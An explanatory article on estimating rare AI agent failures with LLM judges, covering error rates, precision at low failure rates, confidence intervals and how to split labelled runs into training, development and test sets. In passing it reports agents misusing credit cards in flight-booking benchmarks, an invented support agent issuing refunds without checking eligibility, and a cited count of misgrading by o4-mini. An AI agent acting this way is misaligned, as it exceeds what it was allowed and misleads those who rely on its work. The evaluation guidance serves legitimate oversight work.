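# Measuring rare AI agent failures with LLM judges: separate data sets, error rates and release gates

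## Agent failures, LLM judges and the four possible verdicts

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools, such as an order database or a payment system, that carries out a task over several steps. A support agent may fail by promising a delivery date it never looked up, or by paying a refund that the shop's policy forbids. An LLM judge is another language model that takes the record of the agent's work as input and returns a verdict on whether one such failure occurred. Developers use judges to estimate how often an agent fails, and some use the estimate to decide whether to release a new version to customers. But a judge can miss a failure or report one that didn't happen, and when the failure is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the actual failures. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the judge's own error rates have been measured.

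### What a run contains, and why nobody reads them all

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first request to the final reply. Anthropic calls a run a trial and its full record a transcript. The transcript includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Other writers call it a trace or a trajectory.

The intermediate steps matter because many failures are not visible in the final reply. Hamel Husain (2024) gives an example in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. A customer asks where order ABC123 is. The agent searches the order database, which returns "not found" and the format of valid order numbers. It then retrieves a note that new customers should look in their confirmation email, and it plans a message explaining the format. But its reply only asks the customer to check the number and try again. The reply looks passable on its own, but the tool results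 show that it is a failure, because the agent had the useful information and left it out. Similarly, "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether or not the agent first confirmed that the customer was entitled to one.

Someone has to inspect whole runs, but there are too many for people to read. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, including customer service, and published logs of 2.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is about 115,000 tokens a run, though some of it is probably repetition, because each call to a model usually includes the earlier conversation. The team used language models to help inspect the logs and found previously unreported behaviour, including agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. Support conversations are usually much shorter, but even at three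 minutes each, 10,000 of them would take one reader 500 hours, who would have to start again with the next version of the agent.

### What a judge is

A judge consists of a model, a prompt and a threshold. The prompt holds most of what is specific to the job. Husain describes a judge he built for Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-language questions into database queries. The prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines for a good query, and several worked examples, each with a written critique and an outcome of "good" or "bad". In one example, the user asked for the slowest trace, and the expert marked the assistant's query bad because it found the longest duration without grouping the results by trace. The judge had to write a critique of each new query before giving a verdict. A prompt for judging refunds would follow the same pattern, with the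 refund policy, a definition of the failure, a few runs with an expert's verdicts, and finally the run to be judged.

The threshold is easier to overlook. Some judges return a number, such as the probability that the run contains the failure, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more clean runs. A judge that answers with one of two words has no visible threshold, but the wording of its prompt has much the same effect. For example, an instruction to flag any doubtful case shifts the verdicts as a lower threshold would. Changing the model, the prompt or the threshold produces a different judge with unmeasured error rates.

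Even an unchanged judge may give different verdicts on the same run. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for this by treating the truth about a response as fixed and the judge's verdict as random, so an error rate is a probability in the ordinary sense.

Practitioners mostly advise using a separate judge for each failure, with two possible verdicts. Husain and Shreya Shankar report in *AI Evals* that the most common mistake is making one judge look for too many kinds of error. They also advise against scales from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. Eugene Yan gives a more statistical reason for two-way verdicts in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*. They make it possible to measure what share of the bad responses the judge finds and how often it flags a good one, which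 is hard to learn from correlations between scores. This advice comes from experience, and Husain and Shankar present theirs as sharp opinions that hold in most cases. Feng and colleagues also use only pass and fail, though they grant that finer measures matter. A yes or no for each run is enough to count how often a named failure occurs.

Some failures can be detected without a judge. If the agent could check eligibility only by calling one particular tool, a few lines of code could search each record for a refund without that call before it. *AI Evals* recommends trying code first wherever an objective rule exists. A judge becomes useful when a simple rule can't settle the case. For example, the agent might work out eligibility from an order date and a policy document it had already retrieved, or it might call the right tool and then ignore the answer.

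### Ten thousand runs and four kinds of verdict

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 runs of a new support agent. In 100 of them (1%), the agent refunds a customer without checking eligibility. The other 9,900 are clean, meaning only that they are free of this failure. The company's judge flags 90% of the failures and mistakenly flags 2% of the clean runs. The company will release the agent only if its true failure rate is below 2%. The counts below are expected averages, and those from a real batch would vary around them.

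| | Judge flags a failure | Judge finds no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains the failure | 90 caught | 10 missed | 100 |
| Run is clean | 198 false alarms | 9,702 correctly passed | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The positive class is the outcome a test is meant to detect. *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide on Chrome for Developers, makes failure the positive class on the grounds that an evaluation is mainly meant to catch bad outputs. The 90 caught failures are then true positives, the 10 missed failures are false negatives, the 198 false alarms are false positives, and the remaining 9,702 runs are true negatives. The usual measures of a judge's performance are ratios calculated from these four counts.

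| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of failures that the judge flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False negative rate | share of failures that the judge misses | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False positive rate | share of clean runs that the judge flags | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |
| Precision | share of flagged runs that are failures | 90 / 288 | 31% |
| Flag rate | share of all runs that the judge flags | 288 / 10,000 | 2.88% |

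Recall and the two error rates are each calculated from a single row of the table of verdicts, which contains either only failures or only clean runs, so adding more clean runs of the same sort would not change them. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes both, so it also depends on how common the failure is. When failures are rare, a judge with a false positive rate of 2% can be wrong about more than two thirds of the runs it flags.

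The flag rate also mixes the two rows. Caught failures contribute 0.9 percentage points and false alarms 1.98, for a total of 2.88%, nearly three times the true failure rate of 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. This judge is right on 9,792 of 10,000 runs, or 97.9%. A judge that passed every run would be right on 9,900, or 99%, but would never catch a bad refund. Chrome for Developers makes the same point with a "lazy judge" that scores 90% on data in which nine out of ten outputs are good. The problem is visible in the lazy judge's recall and false positive rate, which are both zero. Feng and colleagues exclude any judge for which these two rates are equal, because its verdicts carry no information about the truth.

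How much recall to give up for fewer false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For toxic text, Chrome for Developers aims to catch every case and accepts some needless flags, since a needless flag means only a short delay or a human review. A missed refund failure costs the company money it may not have owed, while a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes if people check the flagged runs. If nobody checks them, the 198 false alarms are counted as failures in the estimate of how often the agent fails.

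The company sees only the totals from the table for its 10,000 runs, 288 flagged and 9,712 passed. To split those totals into right and wrong verdicts, it needs human labels, which it can afford only for a much smaller collection of runs. It has to divide that collection carefully into training, development and test sets, and uses it to estimate recall and the false positive rate.

### Sources that count passes as positive

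Sources differ on whether failures or passes are the positive class, which can reverse the meaning of a published figure. Feng and colleagues, Chrome for Developers and the current *AI Evals* count failures as positive. *Validate Evaluator*, an instruction file in Husain's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, counts passes, so its true positive rate is the share of runs passed by a human that the judge also passes. Husain's work therefore uses both conventions. Drupal's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation of an evaluation tool for that web-publishing system, also counts passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take correct answers as positive, which amounts to counting passes.

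Here is the refund judge under each.

| Quantity | Failures count as positive | Passes count as positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| True negative rate (specificity) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| False positives | 198 | 10 |
| False negatives | 10 | 198 |
| Precision | 31% | 99.9% |

If a source treats passes as positives, its true negative rate is the recall for failures, and 1 minus its true positive rate is the false positive rate. *Validate Evaluator* uses an example with a true positive rate of 0.92 and a true negative rate of 0.88. For failures, that judge has a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.08. Using the original figures without converting them would incorrectly give a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.12.

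The formula in Lee and colleagues gives a way to check a conversion. They write *θ* for the true share of correct responses, *q*₁ for the chance that the judge accepts a correct response, and *q*₀ for the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of responses that the judge accepts is then, on average,

(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) × *θ* + (1 − *q*₀).

For the refund judge, *q*₁ is 0.98, *q*₀ is 0.90 and *θ* is 0.99, so the pass rate is 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.10 = 0.9712. This matches the 9,712 passed runs in the table of verdicts. The remaining 0.0288 is the flag rate.

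Precision is harder to convert. When a pass counts as positive, precision is the share of passed runs that are clean, here 9,702 out of 9,712. A report could therefore truthfully give a precision of 99.9% for a judge whose flags are mostly false alarms. Converting one precision to the other requires the counts, or the two rates together with the failure rate. The term "false positive" can also mislead, since in the code of *Validate Evaluator* it refers to the 10 missed failures. Elsewhere, the same file uses "False Pass" and "False Fail" for the two mistakes, which avoids the ambiguity.

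### Dashboards and gates

People who see a bad number on a dashboard may investigate it, explain it or ignore it, whereas a release gate allows or blocks a release by a rule the company set before seeing the result.

The company's 2% limit is a gate on the failure rate, but the judge produces a flag rate. Feng and colleagues use "blind trust" to mean taking a judge's output as the truth. Here, blind trust would block a good agent, because the flag rate of 2.88% is over the limit even though the agent fails in only 1% of runs. With a more lenient judge, blind trust could let a bad agent through. If the judge never raised a false alarm but caught only 30% of failures, an agent that refunded without a check in 5% of runs would have a flag rate of 1.5% and pass.

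## How rarity affects precision and the certainty of error rates

Only 31% of the refund judge's flags were right in the company's 10,000 runs. On a test set of 50 failures and 50 clean runs, the same judge would on average catch 45 failures and raise one false alarm, so 45 of its 46 flags, or 98%, would be right. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2% in both cases. Precision is lower in the 10,000 runs because they contain 99 clean runs for every failure, and each clean run is a chance for a false alarm.

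### Calculating precision from the error rates

Let *p* be the failure rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Caught failures make up a share *r* × *p* of all runs, and false alarms a share *f* × (1 − *p*), so

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

At a 1% failure rate, the refund judge's precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. At a 50% failure rate, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or 98%.

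It is often easier to work with the number of right flags per false alarm, which equals (*r* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*). The refund judge has a ratio *r* / *f* of 45, so it makes 45 right flags per false alarm on an even mix of runs, but only 45/99, or about 0.45, at a 1% failure rate. Halving the false positive rate would double the number of right flags per false alarm, while raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase it by only a ninth. For 90% of flags to be right at a 1% failure rate, with recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

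Test sets usually contain a larger share of failures than real use does, because a random sample would include very few. The company should therefore take only recall and the false positive rate from the test set, and use them to calculate precision at the failure rate it expects in real use.

### Which measures change with the failure rate

Measures other than precision also depend on the mix of failures and successes. In the table below, the refund judge's two error rates stay fixed and only the failure rate changes.

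| Measure | 50% failures | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 83% | 31% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy of a judge that never flags | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

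Below a failure rate of about 2.2%, a judge that never flags anything has a higher accuracy than the refund judge.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. F1 falls when precision falls. It also depends on which outcome counts as positive. At a 1% failure rate, the refund judge has an F1 of 0.46 when failures are positive and 0.99 when passes are.

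Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. At a 1% failure rate, the refund judge and a perfectly accurate human agree on 97.9% of runs, but a judge that flagged the same number of runs at random would agree with the human on 96.2%. The refund judge gains 1.7 of the 3.8 percentage points available above chance, so its kappa is 0.46. A low kappa on rare failures may come from the rarity alone.

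Youden's J is recall minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and clean runs at the same rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures and the share of clean runs that the judge labels correctly. It equals (1 + J) / 2, so it gives the same information as J.

These last measures stay the same when the failure rate changes only if the kinds of failures and clean runs also stay the same. If the company fixes the agent's most obvious refund mistakes, the remaining failures will be rarer and probably harder to spot, and the judge's recall will fall.

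Some evidence suggests that balanced accuracy is also the more useful figure in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges on runs by agents that operate Android phones. It compared the success rates that each judge reported with those from human labels, for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. Judges with higher balanced accuracy had smaller errors in their success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79), while the relation with precision was weak enough to be chance. Slightly more than half of the runs were successes, so the experiment couldn't show how the measures would compare when failures are rare.

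### ROC and precision-recall curves

A judge that returns a score has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The table below gives three invented thresholds for the refund judge.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Youden's J | Precision at 50% failures | Precision at 1% failures |
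|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 0.70 | 99.7% | 78% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 0.88 | 98% | 31% |
| Lenient | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 16% |

On a ROC curve, all three thresholds lie close to the left edge, at false positive rates between 0.2% and 5%. The curve looks excellent, and it would look the same at any failure rate. On a precision-recall curve drawn for a 1% failure rate, the same thresholds are far apart, because precision falls from 78% at the strict threshold to 16% at the lenient one. A judge that guesses at random lies on the diagonal of a ROC plot, and its precision on the precision-recall plot equals the failure rate, here 1%.

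People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen clean run. Much of that area comes from false positive rates, such as 20% or 50%, that are too high to be useful for a rare failure. Youden's J can also point to an unsuitable threshold. It is highest at the lenient threshold, where five out of six flags are wrong.

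The ROC curve still applies when the failure rate changes, as long as the runs are of the same kind. To estimate how much work reviewers would face, the company needs a precision-recall curve for the failure rate it expects in use, which it can calculate from the ROC curve with the precision formula. A judge that answers only yes or no has a single point on each plot.

### Exact intervals for recall and the false positive rate

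So far the refund judge's error rates have been known exactly, but a real company can only estimate them. Suppose its test set has 50 failures and 100 clean runs, and the judge catches 45 of the failures and flags 2 of the clean runs. The estimated catch rate is again 90% and the estimated false alarm rate is again 2%, but a different 150 runs would probably give different counts.

An exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. For recall, where the judge caught 45 out of 50 failures, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. A judge with a true recall of 78% would catch 45 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 97% would catch 45 or fewer about as rarely. For the false positive rate, the interval runs from 0.2% to 7%.

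The shortcut in many textbooks, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails on small counts. For 2 false alarms in 100, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, and for none in 100, it gives an interval of zero width. The exact method avoids both problems by using the probabilities of each count, though its intervals may be slightly wider than necessary.

These ranges leave precision very uncertain. At a 1% failure rate, precision is 10% at the worst ends of both intervals and 80% at the best ends. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Fixing recall at 90% only narrows the range to between 11% and 79%, while fixing the false positive rate at 2% narrows it to between 28% and 33%. If the company labelled 1,000 clean runs and found 20 false alarms, the false positive rate would lie between 1.2% and 3.1%, and precision (with recall at 90%) between about 23% and 42%.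 Clean runs are easy to find when failures are rare, though people still have to confirm that they are clean. Labelling more failures would narrow the interval for recall, but failures take more effort to obtain.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred clean runs on slight variations of five customer requests give much less information than a hundred clean runs on different requests, so the interval would understate the true uncertainty.

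### What a count of zero can establish

If the judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would still reach 3.6%. A judge that wrongly flags 3.6% of clean runs has a 2.5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

When only the upper limit matters, people usually allow the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The limit is then the rate *f* at which *n* clean runs would pass without a false alarm 5% of the time:

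(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *f* the logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 100 runs it gives 3%, a little below the two-sided interval's 3.6%, which is higher because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

The company would need a false positive rate of at most 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. Showing that the judge meets this limit therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs if it raises no false alarms, about 4,700 if it raises one, and about 6,300 if it raises two. The judge's true rate would have to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.05%, it would still raise at least one false alarm in 3,000 clean runs 78% of the time.

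The rule of three also applies to an agent's failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues that reported no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. That figure assumes that the detection method would have caught every case. If it caught only half, the limit would double to about 0.21%.

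Observing zero failures is even less useful for comparing two models. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, then tested whether this made insecure code rarer. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the trained model typically produced no insecure code, so both could have had a failure rate of up to 0.15%. Showing that the trained model failed less often took a few hundred thousand runs in total. The number of runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. For example, estimating a rate to within about 20% of its value takes around 100 observed failures, which means 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

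### A judge that "clears" a 90% threshold

Small test sets appear in practical advice too. Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring and evaluating LLM applications, publishes a guide to using a coding agent to test a judge. The example judge decides whether a customer support conversation was escalated to a human. Escalation is the positive class, so the figures need no conversion. The judge caught 13 of 14 escalations and raised no false alarms in 21 other conversations. In the sample report, the true positive rate (0.929) and the true negative rate (1.000) both clear a threshold of 0.90, and the recommendation is "Ship".

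The exact interval for recall, with 13 of 14 escalations caught, runs from 66% to 99.8%. A judge with a true recall of 80% would catch 13 or more of 14 about one time in five. The 21 conversations without a false alarm are compatible with a true negative rate as low as 84%. Both estimates are above 90%, but the data don't show that the true rates are. Even a judge that missed nothing would have to be tested on 36 escalations before the lower end of its interval reached 90%.

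The one missed case is also doubtful. The customer said he would email the company's chief executive but then declined the agent's offer to escalate, and two rules in the judge's prompt conflicted on whether this counted as an escalation. If the human label had been different, recall would have been 13 out of 13. The report advises resolving this conflict before relying on the judge for any decision that requires catching every escalation, and it is an example of the tool's output rather than a real release decision. But a reader who copied the procedure would compare an estimate with the threshold without seeing the interval around that estimate.

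### Error rates of agent judges in 2026

The refund judge is invented, but its error rates can be compared with measured ones. Several papers from 2026 report enough data to calculate the precision their judges would have at a 1% failure rate.

- Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had a judge check spreadsheets against 109 criteria. A violated criterion is positive, so the rates need no conversion, but they are per criterion and not per run.
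- Wang and colleagues count a successful phone task as positive. Their best judge recognised 96.3% of successes, so it wrongly flagged the other 3.7%. The share of failures it caught follows from its balanced accuracy of 90.5%, since 2 × 90.5 − 96.3 = 84.7.
- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, also count success as positive. What they call the false negative rate is the refund example's false positive rate, and their false positive rate is the share of failures missed.
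- Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked judges to name the step where a coding agent made its first mistake. Naming any step counts as a flag in the table below, and answering "no mistake" counts as a pass.

| Judge and task | Recall for failures | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agents' spreadsheets | 88.9% | 1.8% | 33% |
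| GPT-5.6 Sol, spreadsheets built to test it | 96.6% | 0.3% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone tasks, simple prompt | 84.7% | 3.7% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, phone tasks, SPA-Bench prompt | 59.8% | 1.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini, phone tasks, final screen only | 92.7% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 with tools, file tasks | 50.7% | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 with tools, PowerPoint tasks | 88.9% | 20.6% | 4.2% |
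| GPT-6 Astra, first mistake in coding runs | 97.9% | 80% | 1.2% |
| o3, first mistake in coding runs | 72.3% | 30% | 2.4% |

The last column assumes that each judge would keep the same error rates on data with far fewer failures, and nobody has tested that assumption. Most of these judges also looked for any failure of the task, which may be harder than looking for one named mistake. Even so, the refund judge's 90% and 2% are close to the best results on real agent work, so its precision of 31% isn't a pessimistic example.

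The highest figure, 76%, comes from pairs of examples that Poeltl and colleagues constructed, one with a planted violation and one without. The judge raised one false alarm in 327 verdicts on the clean examples. But those verdicts covered only 109 examples, each judged three times, and repeated verdicts on one example provide little evidence of how the judge would treat others. With one false alarm in 109 separate examples, the interval for the false alarm rate would reach 5%.

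When the same judge checked the work of real agents, its false positive rate was about six times higher. Experts had labelled only 12 spreadsheets, but each was checked against many criteria, which yielded 1,152 verdicts. The published rates imply that nearly a fifth of the criteria were violated, and at that rate 92% of the judge's flags were correct. If 1% of the criteria were violated, a judge with the same error rates would be correct in 33% of its flags.

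A false positive rate of 1.8% also adds up over many checks. A perfect spreadsheet would receive about two false alarms on average across 109 checks, and if the errors were independent, it would receive none only 13% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow one to three violations, depending on how important the criteria are, and calculate that a perfect spreadsheet then passes 94.6% of the time. This also lets some spreadsheets with real violations pass. False positives add up in the same way when a company follows the usual advice and runs a separate judge for each kind of failure. Ten independent judges, each with a false positive rate of 2%, would together flag 18% of clean runs.

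The phone results show that a change in the failure rate can reverse the ranking of two judges by accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt was right on 90.9% of runs, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a prompt from the SPA-Bench benchmark was right on 80.1%. At a 1% failure rate, the same error rates would make Gemini 96.2% accurate and Qwen 97.8%, even though Qwen misses 40% of failures. Gemini would still have the higher Youden's J, at 0.81 to Qwen's 0.58.

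The model behind a judge affects which mistakes it makes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges called failures, often because they relied on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen, there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges called successes. In some of these, the agent had ignored a condition in the task, such as finding the "nearest" car park.

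Shi and colleagues tested whether judges perform better when they can use tools to inspect the files or documents an agent leaves behind. On file tasks, tools reduced DeepSeek-v3.2's false positive rate from 30.5% to 8.6%, but the model caught about half of the failures with or without tools. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each outside it. The judge concluded that the strict reading required moving every copy, but still accepted the agent's version as "defensible".

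The F1 scores in that paper need careful reading because they count successes as positive. The error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs were successful. A judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 0.62 on them, higher than DeepSeek-v3.2's 0.60 without tools, even though DeepSeek's verdicts contained some information about which runs succeeded. The published figures for DeepSeek with tools on database tasks also contain an error, since the recall of 72.6% for successes and the false negative rate of 6.4% should add up to 100%. Only the false negative rate fits the reported F1.

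Newer models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Shen and colleagues gave judges 47 failed and 10 successful coding runs by one agent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed only one failed run but named a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 4 of the successful runs and the older o3 flagged 3, but they missed 11 and 13 of the failed runs. When judging a second, weaker agent, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each named a mistake in all 10 successful runs. Poeltl and colleagues also found that a stronger model, Fable 5.1, was stricter than their usual judge, but this doesn't show which of the two was right.

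The coding results probably overstate how often these models would call a good run a failure. Asking a judge for the first mistake encourages it to find one, and an agent can make a real mistake and correct it before finishing. However, a human reader given the same instructions flagged only 1 of the 10 successful runs.

Ten runs is also a very small sample. The confidence interval for 8 out of 10 is 44% to 97%. Claude Opus 5.5, which read the runs in the same format as the human, flagged none of the 10 and caught 19 of 30 failed runs. If its false positive rate were zero, its precision would be 100%. But zero flags in 10 runs is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 31%, and its precision could then be as low as 2% at a 1% failure rate. Even the largest set of clean cases behind the table, about 940 satisfied criteria from 12 spreadsheets, is far smaller than the 3,000 independent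 cases needed to establish a false positive rate below 0.1%.

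## What the training, development and test sets are for

A judge's measured error rates apply to new runs only if they were measured on runs that nobody used to build the judge. A company therefore divides its human-labelled runs into three sets, and each run should belong to only one. The company takes examples for the judge's prompt from the training set, uses the development set to find where the judge needs revising, and measures the finished judge on the test set.

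Suppose the refund company has labelled 100 runs, 50 with bad refunds and 50 clean. It randomly assigns 15 to training, 45 to development and 40 to testing, with about equal numbers of failures and clean runs in each set.

### Training runs supply the examples

The judge's prompt might include three of the bad refunds and three of the clean runs from the training set, each with an expert's critique. *Validate Evaluator* recommends using only clear-cut cases as examples. The company should divide its runs into the three sets before choosing these examples. If it picked the clearest cases from all 100 runs, the other two sets would have too many difficult runs, and the judge would look worse than it is.

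If a training example also appears in the test set, the judge has the correct answer in its prompt. Suppose a judge catches 80% of new failures, and 4 of the 20 failures in the test set are also in its prompt. It will probably catch all of those 4 and, on average, 12.8 of the other 16, for a measured recall of 84%. Overlap between the training and development sets inflates the development score in the same way, so the company may stop revising the judge too early.

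### Development runs guide the revisions

The company runs the judge on the 45 development runs and reads every case where its verdict differs from the human label. If the judge passes too many failures, *Validate Evaluator* suggests strengthening the definition of failure or adding an example of the difficult case. If it flags too many clean runs, the prompt should explain more clearly what counts as clean. The company can also swap in different training examples or split the criterion into narrower ones. It then tests the new version on the same 45 runs. A few rounds may be enough. Husain reports in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* that his judge for Honeycomb agreed with Honeycomb's expert more than 90% of the time after three rounds, on data in which about half the queries were bad.

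Development runs also help with choices other than wording. *AI Evals* advises giving a judge only the parts of a run it needs, since irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. The company can test whether the refund judge needs the customer's past orders by removing them and checking whether the judge's agreement with the human labels changes. It can compare models in the same way.

Each of these decisions fits the judge more closely to the 45 development runs, even though the prompt contains none of those runs. Suppose the judge misses a run in which the agent refunded a broken kettle because the customer sent a photo. An engineer adds a rule about photos, and the judge now catches that run, which raises its development recall by 1 failure in 22. Its recall on new runs hardly changes, because few new failures involve photos. *AI Evals* calls this overfitting.

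Luck also inflates the development score. A judge with a true recall of 80% has a 15% chance of catching at least 20 of 22 failures, which would put its measured recall above 90%. If the company tried five such judges and their mistakes were independent, at least one would score above 90% with a probability of 57%. Similar prompts usually lead to similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of several scores is still too high on average. Automated tools that search for a better prompt make this worse, because they may run the judge hundreds or thousands of times.

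In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured a similar effect on 2,047 tabular data sets. Choosing among model configurations by their scores on held-out data raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 0.040, with some increase in 92% of the data sets. The part of the effect due to luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. The median data set had about 1,900 rows, so the effect could be larger for a choice based on 45 runs. However, Roth leaves open whether the results carry over from tables to text.

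If the judge returns a score, the company also uses development runs to choose the threshold. It calculates recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds, then weighs the harm from missed failures against the harm from false alarms at the failure rate it expects in use. The 23 clean runs in its development set are too few to compare false positive rates. A strict threshold with a false positive rate of 0.2% has a 95% chance of raising no false alarms on them, and a looser one with a rate of 2% has a 63% chance, so the two will often look equally good. On 500 clean runs, they would raise about 1 and 10 false alarms respectively. Choosing the threshold on the test set would favour the one that happened to do best on those runs, and the reported error rates would be too low.

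### The test set measures the frozen judge

After the revisions, the company freezes the judge's model, its prompt and examples, its threshold, and the format of the runs it receives. *Validate Evaluator* recommends specifying an exact model version, because providers update models without notice. The company then runs the judge on the test set once and reports its recall and false positive rate.

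A run in both the development and test sets spoils this measurement, because the company has already adjusted the judge to handle it correctly. The same happens if the company revises the judge after seeing the test results and then retests it on the same runs.

A test score far below the development score may indicate overfitting, but *AI Evals* notes that small samples or differences between the sets can also cause a gap. If the judge has overfitted, the company should return to development and set aside a new test set for the final check.

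### The Husain and Shankar recipe

The division into 15, 45 and 40 runs follows the sample code in *Validate Evaluator*, which recommends about 100 labelled runs for each kind of failure, half of them failures. Husain and Shankar assign 10–20% of the runs to training, 40–45% to development and 40–45% to testing. The developer revises the judge until it agrees with the human on more than 90% of the passes and more than 90% of the failures in the development set. The minimum acceptable figure is 80% for each. The developer runs the test only after finishing these revisions.

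In this recipe, 90% is a signal to stop revising. Drupal's evaluation tool counts a judge as trusted when both rates reach that same figure, and individual sites can't change the threshold.

A test set of 40 runs is too small for such a precise claim. About 20 of the runs are failures. If the judge catches 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with an exact 95% interval of 68% to 99%. If it raises no false alarms on the 20 clean runs, its false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. At that rate, with a recall of 90% and a failure rate of 1%, only 5% of its flags would be correct. *Validate Evaluator* warns that intervals become wide with fewer than 60 labelled runs, but they are already wide with 100.

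A small test set can still identify a bad judge. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. The models recognised more than 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad. A judge with 25% recall would catch about 5 of 20 failures, and the interval for that result, 9% to 49%, is far below any acceptable recall. Even a judge with 50% recall would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching at least 18 of 20, but one with 80% recall would have about a 1 in 5 chance. So the recipe can reject a judge that misses most failures, but it can't reliably distinguish 80% recall from 90%.

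More labels would help, as the table shows for a measured recall of 90%.

| Failures in the test set | Failures caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

*AI Evals* recommends somewhat more than the instruction file does, with 100 to 200 labelled runs for each kind of failure and, where possible, 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 clean runs in both the development and test sets. A balanced test set with 30 failures has 60 runs. If the test set is 40–45% of the total, the company would need about 133 to 150 labelled runs. The percentages matter less as the collection grows, because a prompt needs only a few examples and most of the extra labels can go to development and testing.

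Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection during development. The company could set aside 60 of its 100 runs as a test set and divide the other 40 into five groups of eight. It would then take examples for the prompt from four groups, run the judge on the fifth, and repeat this until the judge has been run on every group. All 40 runs would contribute to the development score, and no run would be judged with its own label in the prompt. With this split, the test set would have 30 failures instead of 20.

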